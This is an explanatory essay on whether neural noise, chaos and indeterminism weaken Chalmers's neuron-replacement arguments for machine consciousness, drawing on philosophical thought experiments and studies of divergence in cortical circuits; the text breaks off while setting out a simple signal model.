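# Do neural noise and indeterminism undermine the neuron-replacement argument for conscious machines?

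## What is the neuron-replacement argument, and where does it assume determinism?

The neuron-replacement argument uses a thought experiment to argue that a machine could be conscious. Surgeons replace the nerve cells (neurons) of a living brain one by one with silicon chips, each of which does exactly the job of the cell it replaces, until the whole brain is electronic. If the person's experience would stay the same from the first chip to the last, then consciousness depends on how the parts of a brain work together and not on what they are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its best-known form in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) and repeated it with small changes in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

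Consciousness here means experience, such as what it is like to see a red shirt or have a throbbing headache. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience qualia. Most parties to the debate accept that experience has a physical basis, but they disagree about which physical properties matter. Some think biochemistry is essential, so a silicon brain would feel nothing however well it worked. Others think organisation is enough. Ned Block objected that the population of China could in principle act out the organisation of a brain, and John Searle that a set of water pipes could. Both found it absurd that such a system would have experiences. Chalmers answers that it seems just as odd for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, yet they do. Intuition alone doesn't settle the dispute, so he tries to settle it with the replacement scenario.

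### Earlier versions of the thought experiment

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1980) gave an early version of the argument in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, a reply to Searle. Searle had argued the same year that running the right program is not enough for understanding, because a mind also needs the brain's "causal powers". Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing brain cells a few at a time, with each cell's input and output kept the same. On Searle's view, he wrote, the person would probably go on talking exactly as before but would at some point stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn found this astonishing and counted it against Searle. This early version was about meaning rather than experience.

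In *After Life* (1989), adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec told the story as a hopeful one about escaping the limits of the body. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that models that layer. The program receives the same inputs as the tissue, a screen highlights any discrepancy between their outputs, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the match is "nearly perfect". While the patient holds down a button, electrodes override the tissue and feed the program's output to the rest of the brain. The patient presses and releases the button a few times and should feel no difference. The surgeon removes the layer and moves on to the next only after this test. Chalmers's second argument later relies on a similar switch.

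In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle distinguished three ways the scenario could end. The chips might reproduce the brain's power to cause a mind, in which case nothing is lost. They might reproduce only its inputs and outputs, so that behaviour continues while consciousness gradually disappears. Or the mind might survive while the behaviour stops, as in a patient with total paralysis. He concluded that behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mind.

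Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, agreed with Moravec. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (Özkural, 2018) recounts Minsky's argument that a simulated brain would claim to be conscious just as the original did, and that there is no reason to think it would be lying. This argument is weak on its own, since a system with no experience could make the same claim. Chalmers adds a close look at the intermediate cases, where the subject is part neuron and part silicon.

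### Functional organisation and functional isomorphs

Chalmers defines a functional organisation by the number of parts, the possible states of each part, and a set of rules. The rules specify how each part's state depends on the previous states of all the parts and on inputs from outside, and how outputs depend on previous states. The definition does not specify what the parts are.

A toy system might have two parts, A and B, each either on or off. At each tick of a clock, A takes B's previous state, and B takes the opposite of A's previous state. Two relays or two people with flags could realise this organisation.

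Two systems can follow the same rules but be at different points in the cycle, as when both relays are on while both people hold their flags down. Chalmers therefore also requires the systems to be in corresponding states at the time in question. Without that requirement, he remarks, his sleeping twin might count as sharing his organisation, and the twin does not share his experiences. Two systems that have the same fine-grained organisation and are in corresponding states are functional isomorphs.

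Chalmers uses "fine-grained" to mean a level of description detailed enough to determine what a system can do and is disposed to do. He thinks the level of single neurons is probably detailed enough, whereas at a very coarse level a brain is just two interacting hemispheres. His wording doesn't specify whether the rules must determine a single next state or may determine only the probabilities of several, which matters when the systems are random.

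Chalmers uses these terms to state the principle of organisational invariance, which says that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same quality. He means it as a law connecting organisation with experience under the actual laws of nature. He concedes that one can coherently imagine an isomorph that feels nothing, or one that sees blue where the original sees red. This does not refute the principle, just as coherently imagining a world without relativity does not refute Einstein's theory. He presents his two thought experiments as plausibility arguments for the principle, not as proof, so an opponent can still reject it by accepting implausible consequences.

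### Fading Qualia

In the first argument, a reductio, Chalmers assumes that his conclusion is false and tries to derive something unbelievable. He imagines himself as the patient.

1. Suppose that, under the actual laws, a functional isomorph of a conscious person could lack experience altogether. Let this isomorph be Robot, whose brain consists of silicon chips.
2. Then there is a series of systems that leads from Chalmers to Robot, each with one more chip and one neuron fewer than the last, and all of them functional isomorphs of Chalmers.
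3. Somewhere along the series experience must disappear, either at a single step or by degrees.
4. It is not plausible that it disappears at a single step.
5. It is not plausible that it disappears by degrees.
6. So Robot is conscious after all.

The second step depends on how the chips work. Each has tiny transducers that turn electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and effectors that turn the chip's output back into electrical and chemical signals. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, their chips can exchange signals directly, so conversion is needed only where chips meet the remaining neurons. At every stage the system keeps a body that can sense and move.

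Chalmers argues against consciousness disappearing suddenly during the replacement, because a whole field of experience would then depend on one neuron, and the laws of nature would contain a brute jump unlike any known elsewhere. He considers the objection that a small cause can have a very large effect in nonlinear systems. He replies that the dependence is continuous even there, so intermediate causes would still have intermediate effects.

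The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually. Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, with players in bright red and yellow uniforms and people shouting all around him. Joe is a system halfway along the series. If experience fades by degrees, Joe perhaps sees a tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red, and hears a distant rumble instead of the roar. But Joe is a functional isomorph of Chalmers, so he exclaims about the vivid uniforms, complains about the noise and, as far as judgement is a matter of functioning, judges that his experience is vivid. He is conscious, rational and cognitively intact, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Nobody knows of a case like that. People who deny their own blindness do make errors this large, but their belief-forming mechanisms are damaged, while Joe's work normally.

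Searle had imagined that, midway through the series, the patient knows he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice report a red object. The patient's beliefs are true but have no effect on what he does. Chalmers replies that, unless minds are independent of brains, nothing in the system could support these extra beliefs or the patient's horror. The remaining neurons are a subset of those that supported his ordinary beliefs, and they are doing what they always did.

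### Dancing Qualia

If the Fading Qualia argument succeeds, it shows that an isomorph has some experience, but not that it has the same experience as the original. Replacing neurons with silicon might change an experience of red into one of blue. The intermediate systems would then see shades of purple and make all the usual distinctions among them, without being wrong about anything in particular. The second argument is meant to rule this out.

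1. Suppose that two functional isomorphs could have different experiences, so that Chalmers sees red where his silicon isomorph sees blue.
2. In the series between them, compare the systems with 10 per cent of the brain replaced, 20 per cent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable steps cannot lead from red to blue, so some neighbouring pair must differ noticeably in experience while at most one-tenth of the brain differs in material.
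3. Let Chalmers and a system named Bill be such a pair. Build the silicon part that Bill has and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup circuit, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the silicon in control.
4. Flipping the switch makes Chalmers the same as Bill in every respect that matters, so his experience changes from red to blue. Flipped back and forth, the switch makes the colours dance before his eyes.
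5. His functional organisation nevertheless runs on exactly as it would have without the flip, so he notices nothing and says nothing unusual.
6. It is not plausible that a rational person who is paying attention could fail to notice such a change. So the supposition is false.

The figure of one-tenth could be somewhat higher, and Chalmers thinks 20 or 25 per cent might still be safe. It has to be small enough that nobody can say the flip creates a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. He admits that the argument cannot exclude a very slight shift of shade, an inversion at the unattended edge of vision, or the possibility that a system's speed or remote history affects its experience, but he finds none of these attractive to believe.

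He also replies to anyone who accepts the dance. The molecules in a working brain change from moment to moment while the functions of its parts stay roughly the same. If a change of material could alter experience without the subject noticing, ordinary people's qualia might be dancing constantly. The belief that people can notice large changes in their experience removes this worry, but accepting the dance requires giving up that belief.

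In 1995 Chalmers considered Dancing Qualia a much stronger argument than Fading Qualia. According to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025), he has since reversed that ranking.

Some philosophers object to these arguments for reasons unrelated to noise. Mogensen suggests that an experience may be a pattern of activity in the whole brain, and that as chips replace more neurons, it becomes vague whether the pattern still counts as brain activity. It would then be indeterminate whether Joe has any experience at all, so he would be neither suddenly unconscious nor mistaken about a faded experience. Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that introspective reports are as trustworthy as both arguments assume, because ordinary people disagree sharply about how rich their experience is, and one side must be badly wrong.

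### The premise that chance threatens

Dancing Qualia depends heavily on its fifth step. After the flip, Chalmers writes, his organisation "evolves just as it would have if the switch had not been flipped", so he cannot give a sudden start, exclaim or even be distracted for a moment. In the 1996 version he adds that any unusual reaction would reveal a functional difference between the two circuits, which by stipulation have none.

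For a deterministic system the step is easy to justify. Chalmers suggests that the backup circuit's transducers might stay attached the whole time, so that both circuits receive the same inputs while only one of them affects the rest of the brain. Write *s* for the state of a circuit, *x* for its input and *f* for the rule that leads from one moment to the next:

*s*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *x*(*t*))

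If the neurons and the chips obey the same *f*, start in corresponding states and get the same inputs, they will be in corresponding states one moment later and, by the same reasoning, at every moment after that. So whenever the switch flips, the rest of the brain receives the same signals from the chips as it would have received from the neurons.

Now suppose that chance is real and plays a part in the circuit. Given everything about the brain at this moment, a certain neuron has an even chance of firing in the next hundredth of a second. There may then be no single way in which the circuit *would* have evolved if the switch had not been flipped, and so nothing definite for the silicon to match. The rule *f* no longer gives one next state, so two circuits that agree now may differ a moment later. Aides argues from this, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, that the two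 could drift apart and the switching between them could become noticeable.

Fading Qualia requires less. Joe has to be disposed to make the same judgements about his experience as Chalmers, and presumably a few chance differences in firing would not stop him from calling a red uniform bright red. Nobody flips a switch in Joe's head, and his neural firing over the next second need not match, spike for spike, what Chalmers's would have been. But Chalmers describes Joe as saying all the same things as Chalmers himself, and a partly random Joe would at best say the same sorts of things.

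### What if no chip can do a neuron's job?

Chalmers considers the objection that a silicon chip could not perform even the local function of a single neuron, perhaps because that function is uncomputable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure could work it out. He sees little evidence for this. Even if it were true, he says, the principle of organisational invariance would still stand, because it concerns only functional isomorphs and there would be none in silicon. He gives a similar reply to Searle's suggestion that the chips might slowly paralyse the patient, since such chips would have failed to duplicate the brain's organisation.

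This is a sound defence of the principle, because the principle is only about what would be true of an isomorph if one existed. Mogensen points out that one can accept organisational invariance and also hold that the laws of nature allow no isomorph of a conscious brain except one made of neurons and similar cells.

But this conditional could be true even if no silicon system could satisfy it, just as "Any exact copy of this key will open the door" can be true even if no locksmith can cut one. To conclude that a silicon system would be conscious, Chalmers needs a second premise, that some silicon system would be a functional isomorph of a brain. The replacement story assumes this when it gives each chip "precisely the same local function" as its neuron. Chalmers is open about wanting the stronger conclusion, since he presents the arguments as support for some of the ambitions of artificial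 intelligence, and they offer very little support without the second premise.

Practical obstacles do not count against that premise. Chalmers replies, for example, that too little room in the skull for the chips would not matter in principle. Chance would be a different sort of obstacle, because if a neuron's function includes a truly random element, it is at least unclear what a chip would have to do to have the same function.

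### Noise, indeterminism, chaos and pseudo-randomness

Whether brains contain the kind of chance that makes trouble is hard to discuss while one word, "random", covers several different things.

Neural noise is variation in neural activity, whatever its source, that the stimulus and the measured state of the brain do not explain. For example, a researcher might show an animal the same striped pattern twice and record eight spikes from a cell in its visual cortex the first time and eleven the second, with no other recorded difference. The three-spike difference is noise, although better instruments might reveal its cause.

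Indeterminism is the claim that more than one future is compatible with the laws of nature and the complete present state of the world, including whatever we can't measure. The usual example is radioactive decay. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, two uranium atoms can be exactly alike, so that no instrument could tell them apart, yet one decays this afternoon while the other lasts a billion years.

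In deterministic chaos, the laws fix everything that happens, but tiny differences in starting conditions grow so fast that the behaviour looks random. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, behaves this way. If two double pendulums start from positions that differ by less than the width of a hair, they soon swing quite differently, although both follow Newton's laws throughout.

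Pseudo-random numbers pass statistical tests of randomness, but they come from a fixed rule and a starting value, so anyone who knows both can reproduce the whole sequence. For example, a rule might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12. A rule this small would fail any serious test, and working generators use far larger numbers.

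Indeterminism, chaos and pseudo-randomness affect Chalmers's premise differently. Only indeterminism removes the single course of events that the silicon is supposed to match. Chaos leaves that course in place but makes it very hard to follow, because a rounding error in a backup circuit's starting state would soon put the circuit in a very different state from the original. Two circuits that used the same pseudo-random numbers from the same starting value would stay in step, however irregular their activity looked. A recording of neural noise is not enough, without further evidence, to determine which of these produced it. Aides's objection requires an indeterministic brain, but he grants that whether the brain is indeterministic is an open question. One of his own examples is stochastic resonance, in which added noise helps a system detect a weak signal. He notes that scientists usually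 model it with random noise, but deterministic chaos can produce it too.

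## How random is the brain, and how fast would two copies of a circuit diverge?

Aides's objection requires that neurons be noisy and that small differences between two circuits grow fast enough for a backup circuit to start behaving differently from the neurons it duplicates. Neuroscientists have good evidence for both. The objection also requires that the noise come from indeterminism, which the same evidence doesn't settle.

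### Where neural noise comes from

Noise enters at almost every stage of signalling between neurons. When a neuron is at rest, the voltage inside its membrane is roughly 70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) lower than outside. Signals from other neurons raise or lower this voltage. If it rises past a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels along a thin output fibre called the axon. The axon ends in synapses, junctions where the spike can release a chemical transmitter that raises or lowers the next cell's voltage.

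Spikes depend on ion channels, proteins in the membrane that open and close to let charged atoms through. The voltage changes the odds that a channel is open, but heat constantly jostles the protein, so a single channel flips open and shut at irregular moments even when the voltage is steady. In a large cell most of this averages out. If *N* channels each have probability *p* of being open, independently of one another, the fraction that is open fluctuates with a standard deviation of

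√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

With *p* at one half, this is 5 per cent for a hundred channels and 0.05 per cent for a million. The squid's giant axon, which can be a millimetre across, has so many channels that it behaves almost deterministically. Most axons in a mammal's brain are far thinner. In the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, the side branches that link neurons to their neighbours average about 0.3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across.

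A thin axon has fewer ion channels to average over, and each channel has more effect because a fibre's electrical resistance rises as it narrows. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, call the resulting channel noise an inescapable part of how spikes work. In simulations reported in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*, a single channel opening by chance can set off a spike in an axon thinner than about 0.1 micrometres, and the axon produces more than five spurious spikes a second. Such an axon would be useless for sending signals, and the thinnest axons known in any species are about 0.1 micrometres across.

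Somewhat thicker axons do deliver their spikes, but the arrival times vary. In simulations of an axon 0.2 micrometres wide, channel noise alone shifts a spike's arrival by something like a millisecond. It also changes the spike's shape, which affects how much transmitter the synapse releases. Neishabouri and Faisal (2014), in *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability*, calculated that in C-fibres, the very thin axons that carry pain signals, a single spike's height can vary by up to 20 millivolts and its width by up to half a millisecond as it travels.

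Transmitter release is itself uncertain. The arriving spike opens calcium channels at the end of the axon, and the calcium that flows in may cause a vesicle, a packet of about 2,000 transmitter molecules, to fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap between the cells. So few molecules take part that their fluctuations don't average out. Many synapses in the brain release either one vesicle or none. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) puts the probability of release at about 50 per cent for synapses between certain large cells in slices of rat cortex, and about 10 per cent for the same synapses in the living brain. If one neuron contacted another through five such synapses, each acting independently, a spike would fail to reach the second neuron about 3 per cent of the time in the slice and 59 per cent of the time in the living animal.

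Vesicles also sometimes release transmitter without a spike. The effect of each release varies because vesicles hold different amounts of transmitter and open in different places, and the molecules diffuse irregularly across the gap. At many synapses, these molecular events can account for all the variation that experimenters see from one spike to the next.

Finally, a cortical neuron receives input from thousands of other neurons. This background input consists of spikes that have their own causes, though an experimenter studying a stimulus tends to treat most of it as noise. Some of its irregularity originates in channels and synapses elsewhere, and some may reflect how alert the animal is or what it is about to do.

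### Why variable firing does not prove indeterminism

Several experiments suggest that the variation in a neuron's responses to a repeated stimulus does not measure how random the neuron is.

In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) repeatedly stimulated individual neurons in slices of rat cortex. Spike times were imprecise under a constant stimulus, but when the stimulus fluctuated like synaptic input, the same neurons reproduced their spike times to within a millisecond.

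The difference comes from how quickly the voltage crosses the threshold. As a rough rule,

error in spike time ≈ size of the voltage noise ÷ speed at which the voltage is rising

Suppose the noise is 0.5 millivolts. If the voltage rises at 0.1 millivolts per millisecond, as it may under constant input, the spike can come about 5 milliseconds early or late. If a sudden input makes the voltage rise at 5 millivolts per millisecond, the error shrinks to about 0.1 milliseconds. The same neuron with the same noise can therefore look unreliable or very precise, depending on its input.

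Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) compared neurons in slices with neurons in living animals and argued that the spiking mechanism isn't noisy in the living brain either. If that is right, a cortical neuron that fires erratically in an animal is probably responding to erratic input. The slice experiments show that neurons turn voltage into spikes reliably, but injecting current through an electrode bypasses the synapses, the noisiest part of the pathway, so the experiments don't show that neurons pass signals to one another reliably. Spiking itself is also unreliable in some inhibitory neurons (cells whose spikes make other cells less likely to fire), which fire irregularly under constant current, apparently because of channel noise.

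A neuron that follows a fixed rule will fire irregularly if its input is irregular, and in a network its output becomes input for other neurons, so erratic input doesn't need a random source. Shadlen and Newsome (1995) defended a model in which excitation and inhibition rise and fall together and nearly cancel out. The voltage then wanders up and down until it happens to reach the firing threshold, which makes the intervals between spikes nearly random. The details of this model are in dispute. The review *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* cites recordings from living animals in which the voltage changes little for a while and then makes large, brief jumps, as it would if many input neurons fired together. Synchronized input of this kind could also produce irregular firing without randomness in the cell.

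Some of the variation is related to the animal's behavior, and a researcher who recorded only the images it saw and the spikes would count that variation as noise. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, recorded more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. The neurons were active even without a visual stimulus, and this activity had a complicated structure that was partly related to what the mouse was doing. The researchers could predict a large fraction of the activity from a video of the mouse's face. The same signal appeared across the forebrain, and when the mouse saw an image, the response to it was added to the signal without interrupting it.

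Flies show a similar pattern. *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* imaged neurons in a large part of the brain as the flies moved, and found that the activity of most rose or fell with running and flailing. A good deal of activity didn't correlate directly with behaviour, but small clusters of neighbouring neurons shared this activity, so it too had structure.

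Some neurons can look very regular when experimenters track behaviour carefully. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons in the whisker area of the mouse cortex while tracking when the whiskers touched something. They compared the variation in the responses with that of a Poisson process, a standard model of random events in which the variance of the count equals its mean. A neuron that averages half a spike per touch would have a variance of 0.5 under this model. Because a neuron can't fire half a spike, the lowest possible variance is 0.25, which occurs when it fires one spike on half the touches and none on the rest. The responses varied less than a Poisson process would, and often reached the minimum possible for their average spike count. Chance could still play a part even at that minimum,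 because the spike count doesn't explain why one touch produced a spike and another didn't.

Neural noise is therefore partly a measure of what researchers have failed to record. To find out how much variation would remain if everything else were the same, researchers would have to restore a brain to its exact earlier state and let it run again. Nobody can do this with a living brain, but two methods come close.

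### What a single extra spike does

Suppose two runs of the same circuit differ by a single spike. If the extra spike causes, on average, less than one further spike in the neurons it reaches, the disturbance will die out. If it causes more than one, the disturbance will grow, and the two runs will soon have different patterns of activity.

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, estimated this number in the whisker region of anaesthetised rats. They injected tiny pulses of current into 40 neurons and measured how much each pulse raised the chance of a spike in the next 5 milliseconds. From this they worked out that one incoming spike raises that chance by about 0.019 on average. Anatomical studies suggest that each neuron connects to about 1,500 others, give or take 500, so

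1,500 × 0.019 ≈ 28

One extra spike should therefore cause about 28 more, give or take 13. Even the low end, 15, is far above one. If nothing held the growth back, five such steps would produce about 17 million extra spikes. But the disturbance also reaches inhibitory neurons, which prevent some spikes that would otherwise have happened, and the extra and missing spikes increasingly cancel out. Growth stops when the two runs differ about as much as they ever will.

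London and colleagues calculated the figure of 28 rather than counting the extra spikes, but they did test one of its consequences. They triggered single spikes in one neuron while a probe with 16 recording sites listened to its neighbours. The calculation predicted that the average firing rate of nearby neurons would rise by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second. In ten experiments, it rose by 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second over the first 10 to 20 milliseconds. This is good evidence that the estimate is roughly right, at least in that region and under anaesthesia, which the researchers thought made little difference to this number. A disturbance much larger than one extra spike in a single cell can affect behaviour. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* reports that rodents can detect a rapid train of spikes that an experimenter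 triggers in one neuron of this region.

London and colleagues estimate that the differences level off at fluctuations of 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in a neuron's voltage, enough to upset the timing of most spikes. To time a spike to within a millisecond despite this noise, the voltage would have to jump by about twice that amount in a millisecond. In their recordings, a typical neuron made such a jump about once in three hours. They concluded that the cortex mainly uses a code that doesn't depend on exact spike times, such as the average firing rate of many neurons. They acknowledge that spikes can be more precise when a fast-changing stimulus sends a wave of activity through the cortex, and that anaesthesia may make large voltage jumps rarer.

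### Restarting a simulated circuit from the same state

The other way is to simulate the circuit, because a computer can save the complete state of a simulation and restart it from there. Nolte and colleagues did this with a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons, about 8 million connections and about 36 million synapses. Each synapse had its own chance of failing to release transmitter or of releasing it spontaneously. They ran the model, saved its state, and then ran it twice from that state. The two runs differed only in the random numbers that decided, for example, which synapses failed.

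The two runs diverged almost at once. The researchers measured the average difference between each neuron's voltage in one run and its voltage in the other. Within 20 milliseconds, this difference was more than half of that between two runs that had never shared a state. Faint traces of the common starting point remained detectable for about 400 milliseconds. The results were much the same when they embedded the circuit in a larger one of about 220,000 neurons, except that neurons at the edge of the original circuit diverged faster because they now received more input. The silicon part in Chalmers's scenario would contain circuitry equivalent to billions of neurons, far more than either simulation, but nothing in these results suggests that size would stop two copies from diverging.

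Nolte and colleagues next removed the noise by fixing the sequence of random numbers, which made the model deterministic. They then added a single spike to one neuron in one of the two runs. The runs diverged again, more slowly than before but eventually to a similar degree. An even smaller disturbance eventually had the same effect, a current so weak that it changed the spike times of only about a hundred neurons, mostly by less than a twentieth of a millisecond. An extra spike uses up a random number and so changes the numbers that later spikes receive, which might have contributed to the divergence. They therefore repeated the test with synapses that used no random numbers. The results were similar, so the circuit is chaotic even without noise.

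Another simulation kept the noise but removed the chaos. Each neuron received a fixed recording of incoming spikes, so a change in one neuron couldn't affect the others. The noise still made the voltages diverge quickly, but the final gap was smaller. In the full model, then, noise keeps introducing small differences and the network enlarges them.

They switched on each source of noise separately to see which mattered most. Failures of release at synapses alone made the runs diverge almost as fast as all the sources together, while channel noise alone made them diverge much more slowly. Any further source of noise would have to move a neuron's voltage by about a millivolt to make the runs diverge faster than synaptic noise already does.

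This probably understates the role of channels. The model included channel noise in only 1,137 neurons, the ones that fire irregularly even under constant current, and it left out the noise in thin axons, which can shift spike times by several milliseconds over a long distance. If Neishabouri and Faisal are right, some of the variation in transmitter release also begins in the axon, so synaptic and channel noise can't be cleanly separated. The model might also overstate synaptic noise, because its synapses release one vesicle or none, and a synapse that can release several at once would be less variable. These omissions cast little doubt on the rapid divergence, since the deterministic version diverged too.

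In all of these runs, the circuit received no signals from outside, whereas a working brain region receives them constantly. Nolte and colleagues therefore stimulated the model with spike trains that other researchers had recorded in a rat's thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, while moving the rat's whiskers. Each run received identical trains, although the synapses that delivered them were still noisy.

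The shared input made the runs much more alike. Plots of the whole population's spikes looked almost identical from run to run, and a few neurons fired at nearly the same millisecond every time. During the stimulus, the average correlation between a neuron's voltages in two runs varied between about 0.1 and 0.4, where 1 would mean the voltages rose and fell in perfect step. This was higher than without the stimulus but still far from a match. Even in the layer where input from the thalamus is strongest, it accounted for only 7 per cent of the connections onto neurons. Most of the extra reliability appeared only when the neurons could pass the signal on to one another, so the connections that amplify noise can also spread a shared signal.

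However, when two runs resumed from the same state in the middle of the stimulus, they were soon no more similar than any two runs given the same input. The extra similarity from the shared state disappeared about as fast as it did without a stimulus.

This is the closest available model of Chalmers's backup circuit, which also receives the same input as the neurons it duplicates. If the backup circuit started in exactly the right state but had different noise of the same kind, it would probably respond to a sound or a touch in roughly the same way as the neurons. After a few tens of milliseconds, though, many of its spikes would come at different times, and some wouldn't come at all.

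How much that difference matters depends on what the spikes are for. In the model network in *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, a very small amount of added noise noticeably shifted the spike times but barely affected how accurately the network represented its input. With thirty times as much noise, the pattern of spikes became unrecognizable, yet the error rose only modestly. Two copies of a circuit could therefore differ in almost every spike while still representing mostly the same information. Real populations of neurons can't be equally robust in every respect, however. *Encoding performance of cortical neurons critically depends on their morphological and neurophysiological properties* (Revah, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) found that how accurately a population encodes information depends on the number of cells, their size, and how long fluctuations in the background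 noise last.

### Is any of this noise due to chance?

Neuroscientists often describe noise in channels and synapses as random without qualification. London and colleagues, for example, write of "truly random events". They are distinguishing noise that carries no information from activity that reflects an internal state such as arousal, and that distinction does not depend on whether the noise is indeterministic.

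A channel opens when water molecules, ions and other parts of the cell happen to strike and pull it in a particular way. In classical physics, the positions and speeds of the particles just beforehand determine every collision, so the opening is unpredictable only because nobody could track them all. Quantum mechanics may make the opening a matter of chance. Palmer and O'Shea (2014), in *Neuronal noise as a physical resource for human cognition*, state that channel noise in thin axons ultimately comes from quantum processes at the molecular scale. They offer no measurement to support this, and the claim depends partly on how one interprets quantum mechanics.

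The simulations show why recordings of neurons can't settle whether neural noise is indeterministic. In the model of Nolte and colleagues, all the noise came from pseudo-random numbers. Each synapse had one generator that determined whether a spike would release transmitter and another that timed the spontaneous releases. The rapid divergence they measured therefore occurred in a system whose rules were deterministic. The voltages would have looked the same if the numbers had come from radioactive decay.

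Chaos also helps Aides somewhat, because it means he needs very little chance and doesn't have to show that every channel opens indeterministically. If chance only occasionally decides whether a synapse releases its vesicle, and this adds or removes one spike, the network could amplify that difference until the whole circuit's activity had changed. London and colleagues' estimate of the effect of such a spike doesn't depend on what caused it, and would be the same if the laws of physics had fixed the spike long in advance.

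## How does an indeterministic brain threaten the argument?

The Dancing Qualia argument works only if the person can't detect the switch between neurons and silicon. In a short unpublished paper on PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, Aides argues that chance might make the switch detectable. The copy there is a fifth draft, probably from about 2015, since he says he retrieved his web sources in May 2015.

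### The ABAB argument

Let A be the circuit of neurons that the switch can disconnect, and let B be its silicon duplicate. Aides's argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that the brain is indeterministic, and that chance alters its states fast enough to matter for perception and split-second decisions.
2. A and B start in corresponding states and follow the same rules.
3. Because those rules leave room for chance, A and B may quickly reach different states and send out different signals.
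4. When someone flips the switch back and forth, the rest of the brain receives a stretch of A's signal, then a stretch of B's, then A's again. In effect it is connected to a new circuit, which Aides calls ABAB.
5. ABAB may produce signals that A alone could not produce, in which case it is not a functional isomorph of A.
6. The rest of the brain may then react to ABAB as it would never have reacted to A, so the person may notice something.
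7. Dancing Qualia requires that the person can't notice anything, so the argument is unconvincing.

The least obvious step is the fifth, that a mixture of A and B may be a worse circuit than either, even if B is as good as A at every moment. Aides supports it with an analogy. Suppose a computer program produces animated art and makes some of its choices at random. Two runs from the same starting state produce slightly different videos, V1 and V2, which a viewer might not be able to tell apart. If someone makes a third video, V1212, by taking frames alternately from V1 and V2, the viewer may see at once that something is wrong with it, even though every frame comes from a good video.

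Aides's analogy works for some kinds of randomness but not others. If the videos show a slowly swaying candle flame, the flame may lean left in V1 while it leans right in V2. In V1212 it would then jump from side to side with every frame, which neither run of the program would produce. But if the videos show the static of an untuned television, each frame is already unrelated to the one before it, so interleaving the videos gives more static and no viewer could tell.

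The analogy also leaves out feedback. A viewer doesn't affect a video, whereas the rest of the brain sends signals back to the circuit that drives it. While A is in control, both A and B may receive signals that depend on what A has just done. This could pull B's activity towards A's, and the strength of that pull affects how much the switch would disturb the brain.

### Two stories about copies that drift apart

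The philosopher Daniel Dennett described such a switch in his story *Where Am I?* (1978), long before Chalmers did. Surgeons move Dennett's brain into a vat in Houston and connect it to his body by radio. Technicians also build a computer duplicate of the brain and feed it the same signals from the body. For days and even weeks, the brain and the computer produce identical outputs. A switch puts one or the other in control of the body, and Dennett can flip it mid-sentence and finish the sentence without a pause. He wears the switch at his waist, with its two positions unmarked, and tries it every few months.

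He then flips the switch during a lecture and immediately shouts with relief. For two weeks, the speaker has had no control over his body and has heard his own voice say things he didn't mean to say. He doesn't know whether he is the brain or the computer. He explains that the two had "drifted just a bit out of sync". Because he was in a slightly different state when the next input arrived, he responded to it slightly differently, and the difference kept growing.

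Dennett doesn't say what caused the first slip, and his story doesn't involve indeterminism. A faulty component or a rounding error could have caused the slip as easily as a chance event, and the growth of a small difference into a large one is typical of deterministic chaos. The weeks of identical output fit a deterministic brain better than a noisy one, because simulated copies of a noisy cortical circuit diverge within tens of milliseconds.

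Dennett's computer also duplicates a whole brain, so the one left out has his own mind and can report two weeks of complaints. Chalmers's backup circuit corresponds to perhaps a tenth of a brain, so if anyone notices the flip, it must be the person whose other nine-tenths have been running the body all along. Dennett's story makes it easy to believe that a switch can go from undetectable to obvious once two copies drift apart, but it doesn't show how much drift Chalmers's subject could detect.

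In Greg Egan's story *Learning to Be Me* (1995), copies of people's brains match the originals only because a machine keeps correcting them. Almost everyone has a small computer in the skull, called the jewel, which receives the same sensory input as the brain. A device called the teacher compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and adjusts the jewel whenever they differ. One man's teacher breaks down while he is shopping. His jewel decides to order apples, then watches his hands order pineapples. Egan, too, explains the divergence without appealing to chance. The teacher samples only some of the brain's neurons, so the jewel was never more than a very good approximation.

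### How big a jump would the switch cause?

The contrast between the candle and the static can be made exact with a simple model. Let *A*(*t*) be the strength of a signal that the neurons send to the rest of the brain at step *t*, measured from its average, and let *B*(*t*) be the corresponding signal from the silicon. At each step, a signal keeps a fraction *a* of its value and receives a random kick, *u* for the neurons and *v* for the silicon:

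*A*(*t* + 1) = *a* × *A*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

*B*(*t* + 1) = *a* × *B*(*t*) + *v*(*t*)

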